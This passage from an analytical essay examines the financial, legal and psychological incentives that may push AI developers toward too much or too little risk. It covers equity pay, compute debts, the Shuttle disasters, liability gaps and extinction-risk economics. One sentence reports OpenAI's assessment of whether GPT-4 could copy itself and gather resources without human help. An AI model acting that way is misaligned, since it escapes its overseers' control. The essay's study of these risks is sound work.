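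With a 5% bonus, the extra risk left clients slightly better off on average because the bet was favourable, so a manager could have thought that investing more was good for clients. That reasoning fails with a 50% bonus, where each euro invested cost the client 25 cents on average, yet managers still invested two thirds of the money. They did show some restraint, since a purely selfish manager would have invested all €9 under either bonus, and they did not invest more when the bonus was ten times as large.

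In *Risking Other People's Money*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2020) tested bonuses, and contracts that pay for outperforming others, on a large and more varied group of people. Participants responded to both "without much apparent concern for stakeholders", though those with stronger social concerns responded less. A developer that hires people who worry about safety may therefore be less sensitive to such incentives than an ordinary company, but the experiments don't suggest it would be immune. The stakes were small and purely financial, and people might take less risk if someone's life were at stake, or more if they could earn a fortune.

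### What staff and founders own

AI developers pay many of their people in shares and options. Anthropic is the easiest to examine, because it had to disclose its ownership before listing on Nasdaq in November 2026. No study has measured how pay or financing changed the way an AI developer handled risk, so the effects described below are inferences from the theory and the experiments.

According to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, holders of Anthropic options had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September, and could already exercise options accounting for about $73 billion of that. These options give their holders little extra reason to gamble, because the average exercise price was only $2.91 and the company sold shares in November at $83. An option can't be worth less than zero, but that protection matters only when the share price is near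 the exercise price. If a bet had equal chances of doubling the $83 share price or reducing it to zero, the holder of a $2.91 option would have $80.09 without the bet and $81.55 on average with it, so the bet would hardly be worth taking. An option with an exercise price of $83 would pay nothing if the share price stayed the same and $41.50 on average with the bet. Options therefore encourage risk most when they are new, and become much like ordinary shares as the share price rises.

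Anthropic also gives staff restricted stock units, which are promises of shares. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports that, as of June, the company still had $23.7 billion in costs to record for these units. They have no exercise price, so their value falls whenever the share price does. An employee with most of her wealth in one company also has good reason to fear its collapse.

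That caution fades as people sell their shares. At Anthropic, staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and up to another 35% after the company reports its results for 2026. The founders and other large holders face restrictions for up to a year. Staff could also sell in April, when the company arranged a purchase of $4.66 billion of shares. OpenAI planned a similar sale for its employees at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. Someone who plans to sell next spring gains from any decision that raises the share price before then. If that decision leads to a disaster two years later, the buyer of the shares bears the loss.

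Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values at $112 billion. The pledge shrinks their gains and losses on the shares in the same proportion, so it does not change which bet makes the most money. It can, however, make money matter less to them compared with things the pledge does not affect, such as their reputations and their lives. But a founder who cares deeply about the causes that would receive the donations may want the shares to rise just as much as before.

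### Bills for computing power

Anthropic has raised most of its money by selling shares, which creates no fixed debt. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion from its listing and another $26 billion from a private sale to six chip and cloud companies. But it has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion.

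These commitments resemble debt because the company owes the money whether or not its products sell and has to pay before its owners can take anything out. The resemblance is incomplete because Anthropic gets computing power in return and can leave some of the contracts early. For example, it pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity under a deal that either side can terminate, according to Next Wave Wire's *OpenAI's $250 Million Jobs Push Arrives* (2026).

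Fixed bills also make caution more expensive. In the base model, holding back costs the developer nothing. Suppose instead that it loses an amount *F* by holding back, because it still has to pay for computing power it no longer needs. Its cutoff risk becomes

(*V* + *F*) / (*V* + *kD*)

With *V* = 5 and *kD* = 50, the developer's cutoff was 9%, the same as society's. If *F* is 5, the developer's cutoff doubles to 18%. Society's cutoff stays at 9% as long as other customers can use the chips, since the payment then only moves money from the developer to its supplier. A developer that could sublet the capacity at full price would recover the payment if it paused, so its cutoff would also stay at 9%.

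Anthropic does not seem to have reason to gamble for resurrection, because its owners have a great deal to lose. Investors valued it at about $2 trillion on its first day of trading, and at the end of September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice the commitments due within a year. OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March but was still losing money when it filed confidentially for a listing in June. An analyst quoted in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI files paperwork for IPO, capping wave of 3 mega debuts* thought it had few other places to find the capital it needed. If demand for AI fell sharply while the bills stayed the same, a developer could soon owe more than it owned, like the firm with assets of 80 and debts of 90.

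Some companies that might restrain a developer also have a stake in its success. An ordinary supplier or lender gains little when a customer's risky bet pays off, so it prefers its customers to be careful. But if a risky bet by Anthropic paid off, chip and cloud companies that own its shares would gain from both larger orders and a higher share price.

A government guarantee would weaken this check further. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that the American government should "backstop" the company's spending on chips and data centres, a remark she later withdrew, according to *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026). With a guarantee, lenders would have little reason to watch what the developer did with their money, and taxpayers would be in the position of the savings and loan insurer. Mint reports that OpenAI was discussing government share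 purchases with the Trump administration in June. A government that owned shares would at least share in the gains, but it would then profit from risky bets that paid off.

### Who controls the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to keep investors' desire for profit from deciding how they handle dangerous technology. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes two special shares that Anthropic set up. The seven founders jointly hold one, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees, holds the other, which lets it elect a majority of the board. Neither share carries any claim on profits or assets. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. It warned investors in its filing that its leaders might make decisions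 that conflict with its financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

Public shareholders therefore cannot force the founders to take a bet they dislike, which reduces shareholder pressure to take risks. But the founders have a financial interest of their own, since each has roughly 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. The trustees receive no shares, so they are better insulated from this incentive. However, the founders and employees, who have the most to gain or lose from the share price, can together overrule the trust, according to the blogger thezvi's reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

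OpenAI's history suggests that pay and financing can undermine a board's formal power. In November 2023 its board, which had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he was reinstated, and only one of the directors who had fired him stayed on. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes the reversal to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable equity. It is unclear how much the equity contributed, because many employees may simply have wanted Altman back.

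When Anthropic listed, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace the training and release of its systems for as long as safety required. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders' votes make this more believable with respect to outside shareholders, but they do not reduce the bills for computing power. A few weeks earlier, thezvi had read the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and wanted any slowdown to cover the whole industry.

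OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 and is now also a public benefit corporation, controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Next Wave Wire reports that the foundation held equity worth about $130 billion at that point. Anthropic's trust has no such stake. A higher share price would give the foundation more money for good causes, which could make it reluctant to stop a profitable but dangerous product. The stake also gives it a reason to avoid ruin, because it would lose a fortune if the company collapsed.

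Both structures could change. An observer quoted by Fortune (2026) said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked state attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement, should its structure make it hard to go public at a reasonable price. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left and their special share lapses. Shareholders would then take longer to replace the directors they elect.

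## Rare failures and harm that is hard to trace

A developer could take too little care to prevent a rare disaster even if it could pay for all the damage it might do and had no debts or bonuses that reward risk. Its managers would probably go years without seeing such a disaster, and if its model did hurt people, the victims might be unable to prove that the model was the cause.

### Ten good years

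Suppose a precaution costs a developer $1 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 2% to 0.1%. The precaution prevents an average of $1.9 billion in damage a year, so a developer that could pay for the disaster should take it. But a developer that skips it has an 82% chance of going ten years without the disaster (0.98^10).

Out of 100 developers that skipped the precaution, about 82 would end the decade with a clean record and an extra $10 billion each. If another 100 developers had paid for it, those 82 would be the most profitable companies in the industry, and their managers would look like the best. A manager who changed jobs after five years would have a 90% chance of leaving before anything went wrong.

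A clean record is also weak evidence of care. A developer that takes the precaution has a 99% chance of a decade without a disaster, compared with 82% for one that doesn't. A director who initially thought her company equally likely to be careful or careless would, after ten clean years, put the chance that it was careful at only 55%. She would need about 150 years without a disaster to show, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the yearly risk was below 2%. Holmstrom showed that any information about hidden effort is useful, but ten years of results contain very little of it.

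### Learning from experience

People who learn about a risk by experience tend to choose as if rare events were less likely than they are. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, tested this on 100 students in Israel. Half of them read the odds of two options on a screen. The others could press two unlabelled buttons as often as they liked, and each press drew a random result from the option behind that button. Then they chose one option to play for real money.

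One of the six problems resembles a developer's choice between paying for safety and risking a disaster. Students chose between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is an average loss of 3.2. Among those who read the odds, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 72% of those who pressed buttons to sample the outcomes.

The button-pressers typically made only 15 draws in total. In such a small sample, a rare event usually turns up less often than its probability implies, and 78% of them saw it less often than expected across the six problems. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who had drawn the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent draws also influenced choices more than earlier ones did.

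Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, reanalysed the data and objected that the students had not underweighted anything they had seen. If 100 people each draw eight times from an option with a 2.5% chance of a prize, about 82 will never see the prize, and it makes sense for those people to ignore it. In Fox and Hadar's own experiment, 46 students accurately recalled the frequencies they had seen. Prospect theory, a standard account of risky choice in which people give small probabilities too much weight, fitted most of their choices when applied to the frequencies they remembered.

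Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the difference between choices people made after reading the odds and choices they made from experience, as Fox and Hadar had argued. Some difference remained even when there was almost no sampling error.

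Both explanations predict that a developer that has never had a disaster will not be cautious enough. The students could have learned more about the odds by pressing the buttons more often, which was free, but nobody can cause catastrophes repeatedly to learn how likely they are. The experiments involved a few cents and probabilities of 2.5% or more, so they are only a rough guide to decisions about much rarer and larger losses.

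If the problem is mainly missing information, telling managers the odds should help. In *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices Between a Described and an Experienced Option?*, Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur (2025) had people choose between an option with stated odds and one they had sampled. Participants weighted the probabilities of both in the same way and favoured neither, so a written warning can apparently influence people as much as personal experience does. But the participants had no reason to doubt the stated odds and no schedule to meet, so the result may not carry over to managers.

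### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011, and 14 people died in two accidents, according to The Planetary Society's *Space Shuttle, the World’s First Reusable Spacecraft*. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the first accident, the loss of Challenger in 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

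The engineers were much closer. At a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing two or more Shuttles in 135 flights is 39%, compared with less than one in a million at a risk of 1 in 100,000.

The space shuttle had completed 24 flights safely before Challenger's last launch, and officials took this as evidence that the next would be safe too. But even if the risk of failure was about 1 in 100 per flight, as engineers estimated, there was a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. Feynman compared the officials' reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

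The engineers may have been too optimistic as well. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used what NASA had learned over 30 years to recalculate the risk at earlier dates. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports that this put the risk of the first flight at 1 in 12. It also estimates that the risk just before the Challenger accident was about five times what a detailed study at the time would have found, mainly because of dangers that became clear only after the two accidents. If the risk was near 1 in 12 throughout, NASA had only about one chance in eight of safely completing the 24 flights before the Challenger accident.

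There had been warnings on earlier flights, when hot gas eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. The design allowed for no erosion, but in one case the gas eroded a third of a ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when someone cut it a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the design has failed, even if the bridge is still standing. He found that standards had slipped in the same way for the main engines. American aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a broken one.

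The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the phrase "the normalization of deviance" for the way people gradually come to treat a fault as normal because nothing terrible has followed from it. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* applies the phrase to the losses of the Space Shuttles Challenger and, later, Columbia. Debris hit Columbia on its first flight in 1981, and engineers had to replace more than 300 of its heat-resistant tiles. The design rules forbade insulating foam to break off the fuel tank and strike the Shuttle, but it kept happening. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), staff increasingly regarded the foam as a maintenance problem with each safe landing. During the Challenger investigation, a senior manager cited foam damage as an example of how well the programme handled risk.

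In October 2002 a large piece of foam came off again. Managers asked for an explanation but let the next two missions launch before the answer was due. On the second, Columbia's last, foam made a hole in the wing and the crew died on the way home.

Organisations don't always drift like this. Feynman praised the Shuttle's software team. An independent group tried to find faults in the team's work. It had found errors during testing only about six times, and the team investigated the origin of each one. Some managers had recently suggested cutting back these tests because they were expensive and seemed unnecessary.

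AI developers also set many of their own safety criteria. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated safety frameworks describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. A company can loosen its framework after a warning that did no damage, and the temptation will be strongest when a launch is due. Hamlin found that the Space Shuttle's risk barely fell over the first 25 flights and dropped significantly only after events such as the losses of Challenger and Columbia. NASA could use what it learned on later flights, but an AI developer whose first serious accident was a catastrophe might have no later launches to improve.

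### When people worry too much

People can also give rare events too much weight. In another of Hertwig and colleagues' problems, 64% of the students who read the odds chose a certain 3 points over an 80% chance of 4, although the gamble was worth 3.2 on average. Only 12% of those who learned the odds by pressing buttons made that choice. The researchers give vaccination as an everyday example. Parents may read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccine, while a doctor who has vaccinated many children has probably never seen it happen. The doctor may worry less, and in this case that is the more reasonable attitude.

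Tiede and colleagues explain how people can neglect rare events in some cases and overweight them in others. People who have never experienced a rare event tend to neglect it, but those who have seen it, even once in a small sample, often give it more weight than its frequency justifies. People are therefore likely to be too careless during a long quiet period, and possibly too cautious after an accident or a vivid description of one.

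Most of the public knows about AI catastrophe only from descriptions, so they may overrate the risk. Developers' staff watch models do useful work every day, which could lead them to underrate it. But they also read and talk about catastrophe a great deal, and some of their leaders put its probability well above zero, as a later section discusses. The absence of a catastrophe so far may affect the staff's routine decisions, such as whether to delay a release for another week of tests, more than their general views on AI.

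### Proving who caused the harm

Even a developer that judged rare failures correctly would have less reason to prevent them if the victims could not make it pay. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical company that releases a powerful model without carefully checking how criminals might misuse it or installing reasonable safeguards. Within months, a criminal uses the model to develop a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and the worm does millions of dollars of damage.

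Suppose the worm wipes the records of a small clinic, and its owner wants to sue the developer in an American court for negligence. She first has to find out that the criminal used AI and whose model it was. The worm may contain no sign of this, and the police may never catch the criminal. Much of the evidence is likely to be in the developer's records. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks, but this evidence comes from security analyses by AI companies.

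If she identifies the model, she must show that the developer owed her a duty of care. American law generally requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property, even if they have never dealt with each other. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from lawsuits over foreseeable misuse, and they might do the same for AI developers. She must then persuade a jury that the developer's tests and safeguards fell short of reasonable care. Industry standards would help her, but courts have few cases about general-purpose AI to guide them.

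She also has to prove that the carelessness caused her loss. Her claim may fail if the criminal could have written the worm without the model, with a version that had reasonable safeguards, or just as well with a rival's model. Proving this may therefore get harder as more companies release capable models, even though the total harm rises.

A criminal's act can break the legal link between the developer and the damage if the developer could not have foreseen it. The victim has a good argument that the developer could have foreseen it, because AI experts and the companies themselves have warned about such misuse. Her loss must also be of a kind that courts compensate and large enough to justify a lawsuit. Lost property usually qualifies, whereas interference in an election might not. If the worm cost 100,000 victims $500 each, few would sue on their own, and victims in different countries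 would face different laws.

Several moderate obstacles to a successful claim can together greatly reduce the damages a developer expects to pay. Suppose a typical victim has a 70% chance of meeting each of six requirements: identifying the model, proving duty, carelessness, causation and foreseeability, and having a loss worth suing over. If these chances are independent, the victim has a 12% chance of meeting all six. A developer with plenty of money would then expect to pay only 12% of the damage, a loss share of 0.12 in the base model. Strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness, but the developer would still expect to pay only 17%. These numbers are invented, and a victim with strong evidence on one point may well have it on others.

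Responsibility for harm is even harder to assign when several companies are involved. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's free model. If the chatbot gives bad advice, the local company's responsibility may be fairly clear, but the law has not settled how responsible the American developer is. Tran argues that claimants are at a disadvantage because AI systems are opaque, and notes that the European Union recently revised its product liability rules partly for this reason.

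Delay further weakens the threat of liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that several years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment. A company that discounts future costs at 10% a year values $1 billion payable in 20 years at about $149 million today, and the managers responsible may have left long before it is due. But the prospect of a long lawsuit can itself make companies careful, and the Superfund study found that plants responded to cleanup bills that were decades away.

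A sudden catastrophe would probably be easier to trace than a thousand small thefts, since governments would investigate it. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" damages unfair. Difficulty in tracing harm therefore matters most for smaller accidents, which could also warn a developer, its insurers and the government that the developer's precautions were failing. Bengio and colleagues call the government's problem an "evidence dilemma". If officials act before they have conclusive evidence, they may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for it may leave people exposed to serious harm.

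## Catastrophes that would kill the developer too

Liability gives a developer no reason to prevent human extinction, but extinction would also kill its own managers and everyone they love. Some people conclude that developers need no outside restraint against the worst case, because they already have the strongest possible reason to avoid it. The argument has four premises:

1. The worst catastrophe would kill the people who run the developer.
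2. Those people want to live as much as anyone does.
3. They stand to gain from AI in much the same way as others, so they would refuse any gamble that an ordinary person would refuse.
4. They are free to refuse.

Developers can expect to die too only in a catastrophe that kills everyone or nearly everyone. Suppose terrorists used an AI model to start a pandemic that killed 80 million people, or 1% of the world's population. If the chance of this was 10%, the expected death toll would be 8 million, but a founder's own risk of dying would be about 0.1%, and less if she could afford to isolate herself. Even a developer that would die too may launch if it expects a rival to launch anyway, because waiting would not save its own people, as the section on races explains.

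### One life in eight billion

One reply to the argument is that a developer's own people are a tiny part of what is at stake. If a developer has 5,000 employees with three close relatives each, these 20,000 people are one in 400,000 of the world's population, so its loss share in the base model is 0.00025%. Almost any successful company would keep a larger share of the benefits than that, so it would accept too much risk.

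This reply counts the gains in dollars and the losses in lives. A founder cannot spend her fortune if she is dead, and another billion dollars may do little for someone who already has several. If a successful launch improved everyone's life equally, including hers, she would get one eight-billionth of the gain and bear one eight-billionth of the loss. Her cutoff risk would then be the same as society's. What matters is how much her life would improve, compared with what it is worth to her now:

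personal cutoff = 1 − (value of her life if the developer holds back) / (value of her life if the launch succeeds)

The base model's formula applies to one person if the improvement in her life counts as her gain and her present prospects count as her loss. If a launch would make her life 10% better, the highest risk of death she would accept is 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9%.

The fear of death is a weaker reason to spend money on safety. Economists value small risks of death using the "value of a statistical life", which they estimate from what people will pay for a slightly lower risk or accept in wages for a slightly higher one. As Polborn points out, a value of $10 million does not mean that many people would agree to certain death for that sum. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the same figure, which is typical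 for American government agencies. It implies that the average American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of dying, more than a year's GDP per person.

Jones then asks how much a purely selfish population should spend if AI carried a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade and spending could remove up to half of that risk. Under his baseline assumptions, it should spend 15.8% of GDP every year. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average was 8.1%, although in a third of them the best amount was zero because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. For comparison, the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP to its response to Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%.

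Those sums are what everyone should pay together, but a developer's founders would count only their own lives. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. At $10 million a life, the precaution is worth $10,000 to each of eight billion people, or $80 trillion. Even at a hundredth of that value per life, it would be worth 80 times its cost. Suppose also that seven founders control the developer, together own a tenth of it, and each value their own life at $100 billion. The precaution is worth $100 million to each of them, or $700 million together, but their share of the cost is $1 billion, so they would refuse it if they considered only their own survival and wealth.

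### How much risk is wealth worth?

*The A.I. Dilemma*, an earlier paper by Jones (2023; journal version 2024), analyzes when people should accept a chance of extinction in return for faster economic growth. The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount to her well-being, however rich she already is. With sharper diminishing returns, each doubling adds less than the one before.

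In the first version of the model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for every year that people use it. People should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because then the loss from a 1% risk of death equals the gain from 10% growth. The average American values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times annual consumption. Under logarithmic utility, the ratio reaches ten after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. If each doubling of consumption adds half as much well-being as the last, people should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never start, even under logarithmic utility.

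In the second version, people face the risk only once, at launch. AI then raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. Suppose again that each doubling adds half as much as the last. On a scale where death is 0 and unlimited consumption is 7, the average American's life today is worth 6 a year. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year and assumes a 1% yearly chance of dying, for a total of 2%. A lifetime of unlimited consumption would be worth 7/0.02, or 350. A lifetime with ordinary growth falls short of that by 1/0.04, or 25, and one with rapid growth by 1/0.12, or 8.3. Life is therefore worth 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, and the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

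Jones repeats the calculation for AI that makes consumption unlimited at once, and for AI that halves the death rate as well:

| Value of each doubling of consumption | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same as the last (close to logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Half the last | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
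| A quarter of the last | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If utility is exactly logarithmic in consumption, unlimited consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and notes that much of economics assumes the returns to consumption diminish more sharply.

These results offer some support for trusting rich founders. Jones points out that the rich should be less willing than the poor to gamble their lives for more consumption. Under the assumptions in the table's middle row, the life of someone who consumes a hundred times as much as the average American is already worth 6.99 out of a possible 7. The same formula gives her a cutoff of only 0.05% for rapid growth, so if money were all she wanted, she would be about a hundred times more cautious than the average person.

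Life extension would remove almost all of that difference, because extra years are worth as much to a billionaire as to anyone else, and probably more. If AI also halved the death rate, her cutoff would rise to 25%, close to the average person's 29%.

Actual founders may also be unusually willing to take existential risks. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, report that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned risks of roughly 10% to 25% in interviews while continuing to build AI. If the benefit of extra wealth diminishes sharply, wealth alone could not justify such a gamble, although the hope of a much longer life might. Growiec and Prettner suggest that the few people likely to make the decision have "exceptionally low aversion to existential risk", judging by their public appearances and careers. They calculate that a benevolent planner with ordinary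 attitudes to risk would pay a great deal to reduce the danger and might prefer not to build the technology at all.

They also count fear of extinction as one reason people discount the future. Someone who doubts she will be alive in 20 years has less reason to give up income now for safety work whose benefits come then. A greater risk of catastrophe could therefore make a developer's staff more impatient for the benefits of AI and less willing to invest in preventing it.

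### Longer life, old age and fame

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes the case for risking death for the chance of a longer life. He considers only people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, their life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it would then raise average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the cutoff would be 33%.

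Bostrom compares this to risky surgery for a fatal illness, since everyone alive will otherwise die anyway. But he notes that few people would bet their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years. He therefore repeats the analysis with each added year worth less as life gets longer, which favours more caution and longer delays. He also says the risk can be read as the expected fraction of people who die. On that reading, the simple rule would approve a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people if the other 3% lived for 1,400 years, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Hardly anyone would think such a launch was good for humanity. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the position that Bostrom's paper supports "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

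A developer can usually delay a launch rather than cancel it. Bostrom also considers this option, which can make AI safer, though people may die of other causes while they wait. Suppose waiting a year would cut the risk of extinction at launch from 20% to 17%. Waiting would raise the chance of being alive after the launch from 80% to 83% for a 35-year-old with a 0.2% chance of dying that year, but lower it from 80% to 75% for an 85-year-old with a 10% chance of dying that year. If the 85-year-old controlled the developer and cared only about his own survival, he would launch immediately, although most people would be safer if he waited.

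Bostrom says that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. Old people may still want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but Bostrom thinks such concerns roughly cancel out, because young people also care about ageing relatives. He summarizes his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the necessary capability quickly, then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

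He also mentions that some people might want to hurry for "glory, profit, influence". Anyone could benefit from a cure for ageing, whoever developed it, but only a few people could be famous for creating superintelligence or have power over it. Suppose a successful launch would make most people's lives 5% better, so they would accept a risk of up to 4.8%. If fame and power made the founder's life another 10% better, she would accept up to 13%. At a risk of 10%, she would launch and they would refuse, even though a failure would kill her too.

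A selfish founder also has no reason to count people who are not yet born. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, concludes that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than are rational for humanity. The size of the difference depends on how much future generations matter, and counting them does not always favour caution. When Jones gives the future more weight, the cutoff for unlimited consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% in the middle case. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%, because future generations would live longer too.

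### Whether the atmosphere would burn

Scientists have faced a similar gamble before. In 1942, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer told Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, that the heat of an atomic explosion might set off nuclear fusion in the oceans. Others worried that it might do so in the atmosphere. A chain reaction in either could have ended all life on Earth, including Compton's.

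According to Compton's memoir, which Polborn quotes, he first thought it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind. He later decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the Earth proved to be more than about three in a million. The calculations came out slightly lower, and the project continued. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a risk of three in a million meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

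The scientists may have been more careful because they were in danger too. Compton's limit was more than 6,000 times lower than the lowest cutoff in Jones's table, and the project assigned three physicists to study the problem. Germany's armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not rule out an uncontrolled chain reaction, and that Hitler disliked the idea of turning the Earth into "a glowing star". Polborn reports that such concerns contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue the bomb.

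Probably no one could have known the risk to within a few parts in a million, though. Polborn calls the idea of such precision "pure fantasy". In any given physical model, the air either ignites or does not, so the uncertainty is about whether the physicists have chosen the right model. Suppose they were 99% sure of theirs, and there was a 1% chance of ignition if it was wrong. The risk would then be 1 in 10,000, about 33 times Compton's limit. To get down to three in a million, they would have needed to be 99.97% sure. Bomb designers made large errors in those years. One early hydrogen bomb was two and a half times as powerful as they had calculated, because they had assumed that one isotope in its fuel was almost inert.

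The physicists disagreed about the risk of ignition. Hans Bethe was convinced that there was no danger. On the drive to the first test, Enrico Fermi joked that ignition would take a miracle and that the chance of a miracle was about 10%. In a report dated 1946, the three physicists found ignition very unlikely but ended by calling further work "highly desirable", as Häggström recounts. The test had gone ahead in July 1945, two months after Germany's surrender had removed the fear of a Nazi bomb. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited.

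Häggström sees the same pattern in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The report said that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources without human help, but that more research was needed, and OpenAI released the model. Compton's physicists could use known equations to estimate whether a fire in the air would spread or die out, but nobody has equations that predict what a new AI model will do.

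### Consent

Compton and his colleagues did not ask the rest of the world whether a three-in-a-million risk was acceptable. Häggström's taxi driver does ask before jumping the drawbridge, and his passengers would be right to refuse, even though he would die with them if the jump failed. If the driver were on his way to a lifesaving operation and would miss it by waiting, the jump would be a sensible risk for him but no better for his passengers. Bostrom's comparison with surgery has the same weakness. A heart patient accepts the risk for himself, whereas a developer would be operating on everyone, including the young and healthy.

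Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they operate, but Häggström doubts that the rule can extend to projects that affect the whole world. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that nothing less than a veto for each person should be called informed consent, because without one people could not opt out. But giving everyone a veto would block almost every large project, including many that have made people richer.

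Häggström suggests collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He sees nothing like that now, though he cites polls suggesting that most people in the West would like to slow the race to superintelligence. Holding back also affects people who have not agreed to it. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and some of them might have gladly taken the gamble. Any vote would overrule either dying patients who wanted to take the chance or healthy people who did not.

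## Benefits that developers do not capture

A developer that holds back a useful model loses profit, but the people who would have used it may lose far more. In the extreme case, patients die waiting for a cure. Economists have long worried that companies innovate too little because they capture only part of the benefit, and the same reasoning suggests that AI developers may be too cautious.

### How much innovators keep

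In a 2004 paper, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, William Nordhaus estimated how much of the value of new technology goes to the companies that introduce it. Suppose a company cuts the cost of making its product by $10. Its profit per unit rises by $10 if it keeps its price the same, but doesn't change if it lowers its price by $10. Nordhaus therefore examined how profits moved with productivity in American businesses outside farming between 1948 and 2001.

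Nordhaus concluded that innovators kept about 7% of the benefit at first, and that this share shrank by roughly a fifth each year. Because customers went on benefiting, the innovator's share over the whole life of an innovation was only about 2%. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he extended the analysis to major industries and again found that innovators kept a tiny fraction of the benefit.

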